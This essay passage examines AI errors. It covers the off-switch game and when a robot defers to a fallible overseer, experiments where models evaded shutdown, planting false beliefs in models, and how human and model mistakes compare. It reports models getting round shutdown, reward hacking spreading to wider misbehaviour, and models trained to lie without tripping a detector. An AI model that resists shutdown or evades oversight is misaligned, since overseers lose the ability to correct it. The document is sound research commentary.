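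Strange errors are sometimes easier to catch than ordinary ones. Anyone who reads that cabbages eat goats, an example from the essay, will notice the mistake. Strange errors are dangerous mainly when nobody reads the output before it takes effect, or when they look normal, as ten times the right dose might. This complicates the essay's proposal to train models to make more human mistakes. Our existing checks would suit such mistakes better, but the mistakes would also be more believable. The essay also proposes asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which few people would put up with. This should expose random errors, but not a myth that the model repeats every time.

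### Counting the errors that get through

These considerations come together in a simple product:

uncaught errors = decisions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of errors that a check stops before they do harm. Suppose people make 1,000 decisions and err in 5% of them. If their colleagues catch 90% of the 50 errors, 5 get through. A machine that errs in 2% of 1,000 decisions makes only 20 errors, but if the colleagues catch only 60% of those, 8 get through. More errors get through even though the machine errs less than half as often. To match the human result, the machine would have to err no more than 1.25% of the time at that catch rate, or the colleagues would have to catch 75% of its 20 errors.

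The figures are invented, and others could favour the machine. If the colleagues caught 80% of its errors, only 4 would get through. Experiments are needed to find out whether people actually catch fewer of a machine's errors, but the sum does show that a low error rate is not enough to make a machine the safer choice.

If the machine is so cheap that people use it for 10,000 decisions instead of 1,000, the same calculation gives 80 uncaught errors instead of 8, even though the machine hasn't changed. The colleagues would also have ten times as much to check, so they would probably catch a smaller share. The calculation leaves out the good done by the extra decisions, which might make up for the extra errors. It also leaves out how bad each error is, and whether the errors come one at a time or all together.

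### An overseer who makes mistakes

In all these cases people decide what to check. But if a machine could choose whether to submit to a check, our own mistakes might give it a reason to refuse. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem using a game between a robot and a person.

The robot has three options when considering an action. It can go ahead without asking, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and waiting for the person to decide whether to allow it. The robot's goal is to do whatever is good for her, but it isn't sure what that is. If she always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the other options, because she will stop the robot only when its action would be bad for her.

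Now suppose that she sometimes misjudges. Let the action be worth +1 to her with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, and let her make the wrong decision with probability *e*. Switching off is worth 0, and going ahead is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If the robot defers, it gains 1 when the action is good and she rightly allows it, and loses 1 when the action is bad and she wrongly allows it. Deferring is therefore worth

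*p*(1 − *e*) − (1 − *p*)*e* = *p* − *e*

This is a special case of a formula in Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. Deferring beats acting when *p* − *e* is greater than 2*p* − 1, or equivalently when *e* is less than 1 − *p*.

Suppose a person misjudges 20% of the time. If the robot is 60% sure that its action is good, acting is worth 0.2 and deferring is worth 0.4, so it defers. It would defer to anyone who misjudged less than 40% of the time. If it is 90% sure, acting is worth 0.8 and deferring is worth 0.7, so it acts. It would then defer only to someone who misjudged less than 10% of the time. Since 1 − *p* is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, a robot that would otherwise act will defer only to someone who is wrong less often than it expects to be.

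Human error can therefore make a machine harder to stop, even when its only goal is to help. The machine's own fallibility may make things worse, because its choice depends on its confidence, which can be mistaken. If the robot's confidence is 90% when it should be only 60%, then with the same overseer it will go ahead and gain 0.2 on average, when deferring would have gained it 0.4. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes cases in which errors in a machine's model of what people value, such as those caused by a programmer's mistake, remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

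Overruling people is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off switch. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that correctly models what they might want can do better than one that always obeys. But they think any real robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. They find that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant things obeys more. They advise designers to err on the side of obedience until the models are better.

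### Objections to the game

The simple version above assumes that people misjudge important matters as often as trivial ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people take more care when more is at stake. In their model the chance of a wrong decision is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(stake ÷ β))

where β measures how unreliable the person is. If β is 1, she is wrong 27% of the time when the stake is 1, but only 0.7% of the time when it is 5. A robot that is 90% sure would then go ahead on the small matter and defer on the large one, which is roughly what we would want. Real people aren't always so careful, though. In Tempe the stake was somebody's life.

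The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that a request to shut down is itself evidence that something is wrong. We can use the game to work out how strong that evidence is. Suppose again that the robot is 90% sure its action is good, that the person misjudges 20% of the time, and that she tells it to stop. The chance that the action is good and she objects by mistake is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The chance that it is bad and she is right to object is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Her objection should therefore reduce the robot's confidence from 90% to 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 69%. If the possible gain and loss are equal, going ahead still has the higher expected value. But the robot should stop if the loss would be more than 2.25 times the gain, and in any catastrophe the loss would be far greater than that.

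Thorstad concludes that strong extra assumptions are needed for a machine to cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically warned it not to. He compares a machine that isn't perfectly obedient to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. This is reassuring if the machine counts a catastrophe for people as a loss. The game assumes this by giving the robot and the person the same aim. If the robot had a misaligned goal, it would learn from her objection what she wanted, but that wouldn't give it a reason to stop, as with the machine that went on maximising B001.

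Even a robot that shares our aims has to hear us correctly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses a digital assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice will refuse in the one case in ten where she would dislike the hotel. This advantage is so small that if the assistant mistakes her "yes" for "no", or the reverse, more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better on average by not asking.

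The robot may also know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

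| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the other kind, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. Both do better when the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the user never misjudges what she knows. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the machine defer less.

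The reason to defer might also disappear. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* raises the worry that a machine unsure of our wishes would learn them by observing us, and that once it had learned all it could, it would have no further reason to wait for our decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch first, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

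It is also doubtful that present systems assess their overseers in this way. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, suggests a simpler reason why models sometimes avoid shutdown. The researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88–95% of trials. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also telling them how to shut themselves down. The behaviour therefore looks more like a response to unclear or conflicting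 instructions than a judgement that the overseer was unreliable, though the reason may matter less than the result to anyone trying to stop the model.

Designers can require an AI to defer to people instead of letting it calculate whether to defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an agent that ranks waiting for a person's decision above its task, so it waits even when it expects to do better by acting. The drawback is that it also defers to people who are wrong. Suppose a good action scores 1, a bad one scores −1 and not acting scores 0, and the person misjudges 20% of the time. If a robot is rightly 90% sure that its action is good, waiting lowers its average score from 0.8 to 0.7. If it should have been only 60% sure, waiting raises the average from 0.2 to 0.4.

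## Whether AI systems hold false beliefs

Describing a robot as 90% sure of something, as in the off-switch game, credits it with something like a belief. People who agree about how a language model works can still disagree about whether it has beliefs. Some researchers have asked what a belief would have to do inside a model, then checked whether anything in the model does it.

### What a belief would have to do

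Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model could have beliefs as a means of predicting text. They are replying to the common objection that models can't believe anything because they only predict text, which they say confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and knowing where the lions were helped them do that. A model might likewise get better at predicting text by keeping track of what is true, though whether any model does so is a question for experiments.

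Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't spend its winnings. On the other hand, researchers can read every number inside it, which nobody can do with a brain. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that sees only these numbers and guesses whether the sentence was true. The simplest kind multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

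score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Researchers choose the weights and the constant *b* so that true sentences score above zero and false ones below. It is harder to tell whether the probe detects something that represents truth in the model, or something that only correlates with truth in the sentences they used.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A model can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

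Accuracy means that the state should mostly mark truths as true on settled questions. The search for false beliefs requires this because we can recognise them only with a measure that we have checked on true ones. But accuracy isn't enough by itself. One team's probe was right over 80% of the time on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to 40–60%, which is about chance.

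Coherence means a model that marks a sentence as true should mark its negation as false and treat rephrasings alike. But a state that tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories would be just as coherent. Uniformity means the same state should track truth about cities, plants and arithmetic. The evidence for that was weak in 2024. In one study, the direction that separated true from false differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

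The use requirement is that the model draws on the state when it answers. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model starts recommending a newspaper instead, the state was probably guiding the advice. A state that met all four requirements would represent the world and guide reasoning, so it would fit the working definition of a belief. It would not meet Davidson's further requirement that a believer understand that beliefs can be false.

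Beliefs should also make behaviour predictable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this without looking inside the models. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players of the party game Werewolf who might secretly be the werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They asked 16 separate questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others about what to do, such as whether to test the patient.

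In one set of decisions, missing a sick patient was *r* times as bad as testing a healthy one. To keep the expected cost down, the model should test whenever the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (*r* + 1). A model that thinks the probability is 25% should therefore test if *r* is 4, because the threshold is 20%, but not if *r* is 2, because the threshold is 33%. Smolin and Wilder assumed that one hidden number *z*, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers, and that it affects each yes-or-no decision in a simple way:

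log-odds of acting = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*, where *b* is positive

They estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often decided differently when the same problem was presented as a bet. The method doesn't require *z* to be right. A model whose answers all fit a 90% suspicion of an innocent player has something much closer to a false belief than a single wrong answer would show.

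### Planting a false fact

When a model says something false, the cause could be a false belief, a guess or a habit of pleasing the user. Researchers can narrow down the cause by planting the falsehood themselves. In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described a way to do this. They wrote an account of a world in which the false claim was true, had a language model turn it into many invented articles and textbook pages, and trained a model on them.

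*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in the model Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, the researchers mixed 40,000 invented documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some of the facts concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing it had learned contradicted them. Some altered a recent event the model knew about. Others contradicted specialist knowledge, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, or basic science, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

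One planted falsehood was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how widely the model applied it, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Then they tried to dislodge the falsehoods. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the falsehood, and had a second model argue against the falsehood over four turns.

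Most of the planted facts held up when challenged, and some of the trained models tried to convert their opponent. The exceptions were mainly facts that contradicted basic science. Giving the models more time to think made little difference. In one transcript, a reasoning model noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. For comparison, the researchers also stated the falsehood persuasively in the prompt. This too changed the model's answers to indirect questions, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. Editing the stored fact directly in the weights mostly had no effect on related answers.

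The model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which repeats part of the Anthropic work, suggests that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. People can be like this too. Someone who says there are no ghosts may still refuse to sleep in a graveyard, and it isn't obvious whether she believes in them.

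Standard probes usually classified the planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But they did much the same for claims that only the prompt had asserted, which the model abandoned when challenged, so passing this test isn't enough to show belief. For a harder test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, added 20 facts that they had not planted, and looked for any direction in the activations that separated the false from the true. They found one that identified most of the false facts, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probe succeeded, the model may not have doubted the claims, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that.

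Planting false facts one at a time is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever appeared in a marked slot in its prompt. The original model acted on a new false fact without mentioning where it came from in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, though the model abandoned these beliefs more easily when challenged than beliefs planted by separate training. The researchers also translated the model's activations into words while it answered. When the slot contained a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up more than usual for the original model, but the trained model processed the same fact much as it processed true ones.

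A belief should also affect what a model learns next. When developers reward a model for exploiting flaws in its tests, it may start to misbehave in other ways, perhaps because it has learned that it is the kind of system that cheats. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by first training a model on about 56,000 documents explaining that such exploits help developers find flaws and are compatible with good behaviour. The training did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. The belief may have been too shallow, or the misbehaviour may not depend on what the model believes about cheating.

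### Whether a falsehood can last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that planting falsehoods will stop working as AI improves. In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider an AI whose makers want it to believe that the Earth is flat. They accept that careful training might achieve this with something like ChatGPT. But the shape of the Earth affects how ships disappear over the horizon, how planets move and how shadows fall, and an AI good at prediction would notice that its beliefs didn't fit together.

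Eratosthenes worked out the size of the Earth from shadows more than two thousand years ago. At noon on midsummer's day, the sun was overhead at Syene in Egypt but about 7.2° from overhead at Alexandria, roughly 800 km away. If the Earth is round and the sun is very distant, 800 km is a fiftieth of the way round, so the circumference is about 40,000 km. A believer in a flat Earth can explain the same shadows by placing the sun about 6,300 km above Syene. At a town 4,000 km north of Syene, the sun should then be about 32° from overhead, whereas on a round Earth it should be 36°. Anyone who measures the angle there will have to give up the flat Earth or add another assumption to keep it.

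Yudkowsky and Soares think a far-future civilisation that truly understood minds might build a brilliant mind with one absurd belief, but they doubt that anyone could do it with methods like today's. The experiments partly support this doubt, since the planted facts that contradicted basic science were the fragile ones. Planting a false fact can also affect more than the belief it targets. Sutradhar and Roger found that models each trained on a single false fact became bad at telling real things from invented ones such as Hogwarts, although the model trained on many marked facts mostly kept this ability.

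Other results fit less well. Slocum and colleagues found that planting facts worked better in larger models and that longer reasoning rarely undid it. They suspect that developers don't reward models for criticising their own deeply held beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares can correctly reply that all these models are far weaker than the machines they have in mind, but their claim then depends on future machines doing a kind of checking that these models mostly don't do. A model whose weights stay fixed in use also can't keep a correction after the conversation ends unless it has somewhere to store it.

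Their argument is also weaker for facts that have few connections to other facts. For example, an AI can't work out Adam Kalai's birthday from trigonometry. Even a very capable AI could keep false beliefs about private matters, people's intentions or anything else it has little evidence about. Some people hope to restrain a dangerous AI by convincing it that it is in a simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would realize that it wasn't, but some recent models have mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

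They extend the argument from beliefs to goals. An AI that is good at getting round obstacles will detect when its supervisors are an obstacle, so they expect an aversion to crossing supervisors to break down just as a belief in a flat Earth would. But experience can correct a belief without correcting an aim, as with the burglar who was wrong to steal, and this weakens the comparison. To overcome the aversion, the AI would need another goal that outweighed it.

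### Beliefs about someone else's beliefs

Some widely reported evidence about models and false beliefs concerns users' beliefs. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models recognise that a person believes something false. In one task, the user states "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks, "Do I believe that?" The answer is yes whether or not the claim is true. The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions of various kinds. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the user's belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. In *Belief in the Machine*, models did better when the belief was somebody else's, getting 80.7% of the third-person questions right and 54.4% of the first-person ones.

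Attributing a false belief to someone is different from holding it. A doctor who notes that her patient thinks antibiotics cure colds has a true belief about what the patient thinks. If she wrote instead that the patient didn't think so, because antibiotics don't cure colds, she would be wrong about the patient even though she was right about antibiotics. DeepSeek R1's mistakes look similar. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, the most recent models in the study were more than 90% reliable at judging whether a claim was true. They seem to have misjudged what the user believed because they correctly judged the claim to be false.

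Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, support this explanation with tests on ten newer or smaller models. When a model checked the facts in its written reasoning, it recognised the user's false belief only 25% of the time, compared with 76% when it didn't. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% across four phrasings such as "I think" and "I suppose", while telling them to check lowered it to 37%. Models also confirmed true claims far more often than false ones when the user "vaguely remembered" them, but the difference reversed when the user "seriously doubted" them. So the models could usually recognise what the user believed, but often judged whether the claim was true instead.

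A low score therefore doesn't show that a model has no beliefs, any more than it would for a two-year-old. Only someone who accepted Davidson's requirement would treat it as evidence that the model has none. A high score doesn't show much either, since a program that looked for the words "I believe that" and always answered yes would score perfectly on this task.

### Being wrong and saying what is false

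In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) got models to give up facts they had just defended, using arguments that offered no evidence about those facts. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. In one conversation, the user got the model to agree that they were friends and that friends trust each other, and the model then accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. In another, the user pointed out that the model couldn't personally verify its scientific sources, and it eventually asserted that the Earth is flat. Newer models often held out longer, but models gave up each of the five facts tested in at least one conversation.

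Sokol and colleagues conclude that these facts did not work as core beliefs, which people protect even when they can't answer an argument. They looked for conversations that would succeed, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary users would manage it. It also doesn't show whether beliefs changed or only answers did, since someone may agree that Barcelona is the capital of Spain to keep a friend happy while knowing that it's Madrid.

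To tell error from deception, researchers have to compare a model's statements with what it represents as true. If it states a falsehood and represents it as true, it is in error. If it represents the claim as false, it isn't mistaken about it, but it may be playing a part or going along with the user. It is deceiving someone only if it makes the claim in order to mislead. Smolin and Wilder point out that testing for deception therefore requires assuming that models have beliefs of some kind.

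Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, made the comparison for historical characters. They got models to speak as people such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible ether, and used probes to test whether this changed how the models represented such claims. They scaled the probe scores so that 0 was typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. After training on 300 in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B talked like the character but showed little sign of sharing the character's false beliefs. The scores for those beliefs rose by only 0.05, and the model stood by such claims 14% of the time when challenged.

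A different kind of training had a deeper effect. Models trained on a narrow set of bad examples can become generally hostile or unethical, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In a Llama model trained this way, scores for denials of historical atrocities and praise of those responsible rose by 0.28. The model defended false statements 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. On this evidence, the training had partly changed what the model represented as true, as well as what it was willing to say.

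Behaviour alone could not have shown this. A model trained with a third method, which teaches a character's outlook more thoroughly, defended its claims 62% of the time, slightly more often than the misaligned model, but its probe scores rose by less than half as much. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether it is true.

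Any such measure also becomes less trustworthy once developers train against it. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for acting on planted facts without mentioning the prompt, and it mentioned the prompt less. They warn that it may have learned to hide where the facts came from without believing them more firmly. Likewise, a developer who penalized a model whenever a lie detector flagged it could end up with a model that lies without being flagged.

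The chatbots that went along with the learning styles myth were probably not mistaken about it, but nothing suggests that they meant to mislead the teacher. This makes them hard to classify, much like people who let a falsehood pass out of politeness.

### What a sceptic can still say

Suppose a model passes all these tests. It writes oven code for 450°F, correctly infers the consequences for bakeries, keeps its position when challenged, and has internal states that no probe can distinguish from its knowledge that Paris is in France. A sceptic could still say the tests haven't shown that these states represent truth. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, any usable set of test sentences will also fit properties other than truth, such as being both true and easy to verify online. This is the same problem as with Smith's sums, and it applies to people too. More varied tests can rule out particular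 alternatives, but never all of them.

The sceptic might also deny that the model itself knows or believes anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a simple argument that it does: models know that Paris is the capital of France, and to know something is to believe it. But the paper also distinguishes a model's knowing something from our learning it by using the model. We learn the temperature from a thermometer, for example, though the thermometer believes nothing. The requirement that a system use its information is supposed to exclude thermometers, because a thermometer does nothing with its reading. But a thermostat does use its reading, and a capable model differs from a thermostat mainly in having more connected states and doing a wider range of things with them. The sceptic can ask why these differences of degree should amount to belief.

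It is also unclear who would hold the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models begin reasoning about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each beginning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which beginning the model had happened to write. The belief might then belong to the weights, to one conversation or to a character the model is playing. Someone who thinks a belief needs a single lasting owner could conclude that there is no belief here. The usual reply is that people also change their minds as they think, but a person doesn't ordinarily hold five conversations at once and reach a different conclusion in each.

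Finally, the sceptic can accept all the results and say that belief requires something else, such as dealings with real ovens or something to lose by being wrong. Smolin and Wilder agree that their results can't refute this, because they measured only how well attributing beliefs to a model predicts its behaviour. This kind of sceptic can make the same predictions as someone who thinks the model has beliefs, including that its oven will heat to 450°F.

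## Whether AI mistakes resemble human ones

Even someone who denies that models have beliefs can compare their wrong answers with people's. Mistakes can be alike in kind, in the items they occur on, or in cause, and studies that seem to disagree are often measuring different kinds of resemblance. Suppose two pupils each get ten sums wrong in the same arithmetic test. If both forgot to carry, they made the same kind of error, and if they got the same ten sums wrong, they failed on the same items. Their errors also had the same cause if neither had ever learned to carry, but not if one had never learned and the other was tired. Two pupils could easily be alike in one of these ways but not the others.

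### Counting shared failures

Two solvers who are usually right will agree on most questions even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed a measure that allows for this. Error consistency, written κ, is how far two solvers fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

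Two solvers agree on a question when both get it right or both get it wrong, and κ measures how far their agreement exceeds chance. Suppose that a person answers 80% of 100 questions correctly, a machine answers 90% correctly, and they agree on 78. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so the expected agreement is 74%. The actual agreement is 4 points higher, out of a possible 26, so κ is 0.04 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.15. The person missed four of the ten questions that the machine missed, when chance alone would produce two. A κ of 0 means that the two agree no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they always succeed and fail together.

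For this person and machine, κ could never reach 1, because the person makes twice as many errors. Even if all ten of the machine's errors were among the person's twenty, they would agree on only 90% of the questions and κ would be about 0.62. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that earlier studies compared people with machines of very different accuracy, so a machine could look unlike people partly because it was more accurate. They also show that κ is a noisy measure. Even with 400 questions, the range of plausible values is about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference that an influential 2021 study reported between people and machines.

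### Wrong answers to abstract puzzles

κ counts shared failures but ignores what the wrong answers were. To compare kinds of error, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some hidden rule has changed them, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most frequent wrong answer was to turn the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

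LeGris and colleagues collected 6,261 different wrong answers from people and 4,166 from two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, running the second at three levels of reasoning effort. For each wrong answer, they took a short program that solves the puzzle and had a language model suggest changes to a few of its lines. They ran every altered program and kept it only if it produced exactly that wrong answer. They reproduced 49% of people's wrong attempts and 51–63% of the models'.

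The programs suggest that people and models both oversimplify. Editing a program in this way tends to shorten it anyway, so for comparison the researchers also made edited programs that still gave the right answer. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs behind people's errors were 19% shorter than the originals, while the comparison programs were 5% shorter. The programs behind the models' errors were also shorter than their comparison programs, by 12% for Qwen and 19–29% for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS simplified less when it put more effort into reasoning.

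People and models also settled for rules that fitted only some of the examples. Such rules accounted for about a fifth of people's reproduced errors and a fifth to two-fifths of the models'. The most common fault was relying on the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. This accounted for 45% of people's reproduced errors and 43–64% of the models'. LeGris and colleagues see this as a sign of satisficing in both.

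They then gave another program one human error and one machine error on the same puzzle and tested whether it could pick out the machine's. Guessing would be right half the time. People solved about 60% of the puzzles on a single attempt. The program was right 68–77% of the time when the machine was less accurate than people, but only 57–63% of the time when the machine was more accurate, which was not reliably better than guessing.

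This is good evidence that people and the better models make similar kinds of error, but the program that tried to tell them apart used only how often each operation appeared, and the comparison covered just 56 puzzles. Some differences remained, with models more often adding arithmetic, such as doubling a number, and people more often skipping a colouring step. The method also looks only for errors that are close to the correct rule. People and machines may differ more in the half of their errors that the researchers could not reproduce.

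People and AI models differ in which puzzles they fail. When LeGris and colleagues ranked 400 puzzles by how often each solver succeeded, the correlation between people and models was only 0.30–0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Among the models it was 0.49–0.82. These latter figures are a little inflated, because three of the four models were GPT-OSS at different levels of effort. Still, when one model fails a puzzle, another model is more likely to fail it than a person is, which matters if one model has to check another's work.

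These correlations are further evidence against Schneier and Sanders's claim that AI errors seem to occur at random, a claim repeated in a United Nations University article on human and machine mistakes. If errors were random, models would not keep getting the same puzzles wrong.

### Soup on the table

Language models are trained on far more text about kitchens than about coloured grids, so their errors might be more like ours in everyday situations. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes with two possible endings. In one scene, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup isn't on the stove, so it should get colder, but people and models often answered that it would get warmer. Both also tended to answer that a wagon would move if someone sitting in it pushed on it.

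People chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Studdiford and Lupyan asked about 11 types of scene in two ways each, making 22 groups of questions. Across these groups, the results of one model, gemma-4-12b, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. This is a best case, because gemma-4-12b matched people more closely than any other model and averages over groups hide a lot of disagreement. The resemblance was weaker on single questions, but it appeared across the models.

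People tended to repeat their mistakes, so they were not just guessing. When Studdiford and Lupyan tested 70 more people and later repeated some questions, someone who had got a question wrong the first time had almost four times the odds of getting it wrong again. Small changes to the scene could also have large effects. 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

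Some of these answers may not be mistakes. Someone who reads about a stew and a cook turning on the stove may assume that the stew is about to go on it, which is a sensible guess even though the scene doesn't say so. In that case, people and models would share an assumption rather than an error. This explanation is less convincing for the answer about a person pushing a wagon from the inside.

The strongest models in the study were more accurate than people but resembled them less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, mainly by avoiding mistakes that people often made. A model inevitably becomes somewhat less like people as it improves, because it makes fewer errors that they could share. If a person is right 71% of the time and a model 90%, κ cannot exceed about 0.43, even if the person also makes every error the model makes. Both models have since had successors, so gemma's close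 match with people is probably weak evidence about the best systems now.

### Familiar biases, sometimes in reverse

Psychologists have documented many errors in human judgement, and researchers have tested language models for the same errors. One standard test describes a woman called Linda who sounds like a political activist. People tend to judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. It cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 made the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), GPT-3.5 made the mistake on a similar question in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 people.

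Those results are now out of date. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5's probability judgements broke the rule 18.8% of the time, compared with 58.5% for people's.

Models have also had many chances to learn the answer to this test. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a model called Jev that answered the original version correctly in all 500 trials. When the researchers edited the question but kept its logical structure, Jev got it wrong in all 500. The trials repeated a single question, so they don't show how often Jev would make this error elsewhere. They do show that a model can score perfectly on a famous test and still make a very human mistake when the question is changed.

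On some other biases, models seem to lean the opposite way from people. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested six biases on seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families, none of them the newest. Each of 30 business scenarios came in two versions that differed only in something irrelevant to the decision. When the irrelevant detail was a number, the models' estimates moved towards it, as people's did when Tversky and Kahneman spun their wheel. But on four of the other five biases, all seven models leaned the opposite way from people. For example, people who have committed to a project are often too willing to continue it, but the models tended to become less willing. Each bias had only five scenarios, and the reversal was statistically reliable for only one bias, the effect of describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses.

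The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models were far from ideally rational, but they were irrational in a different way from people. Irrelevant details moved their answers by about 24–30% of the scale on average, which is a bias even when the shift is the reverse of the human one.

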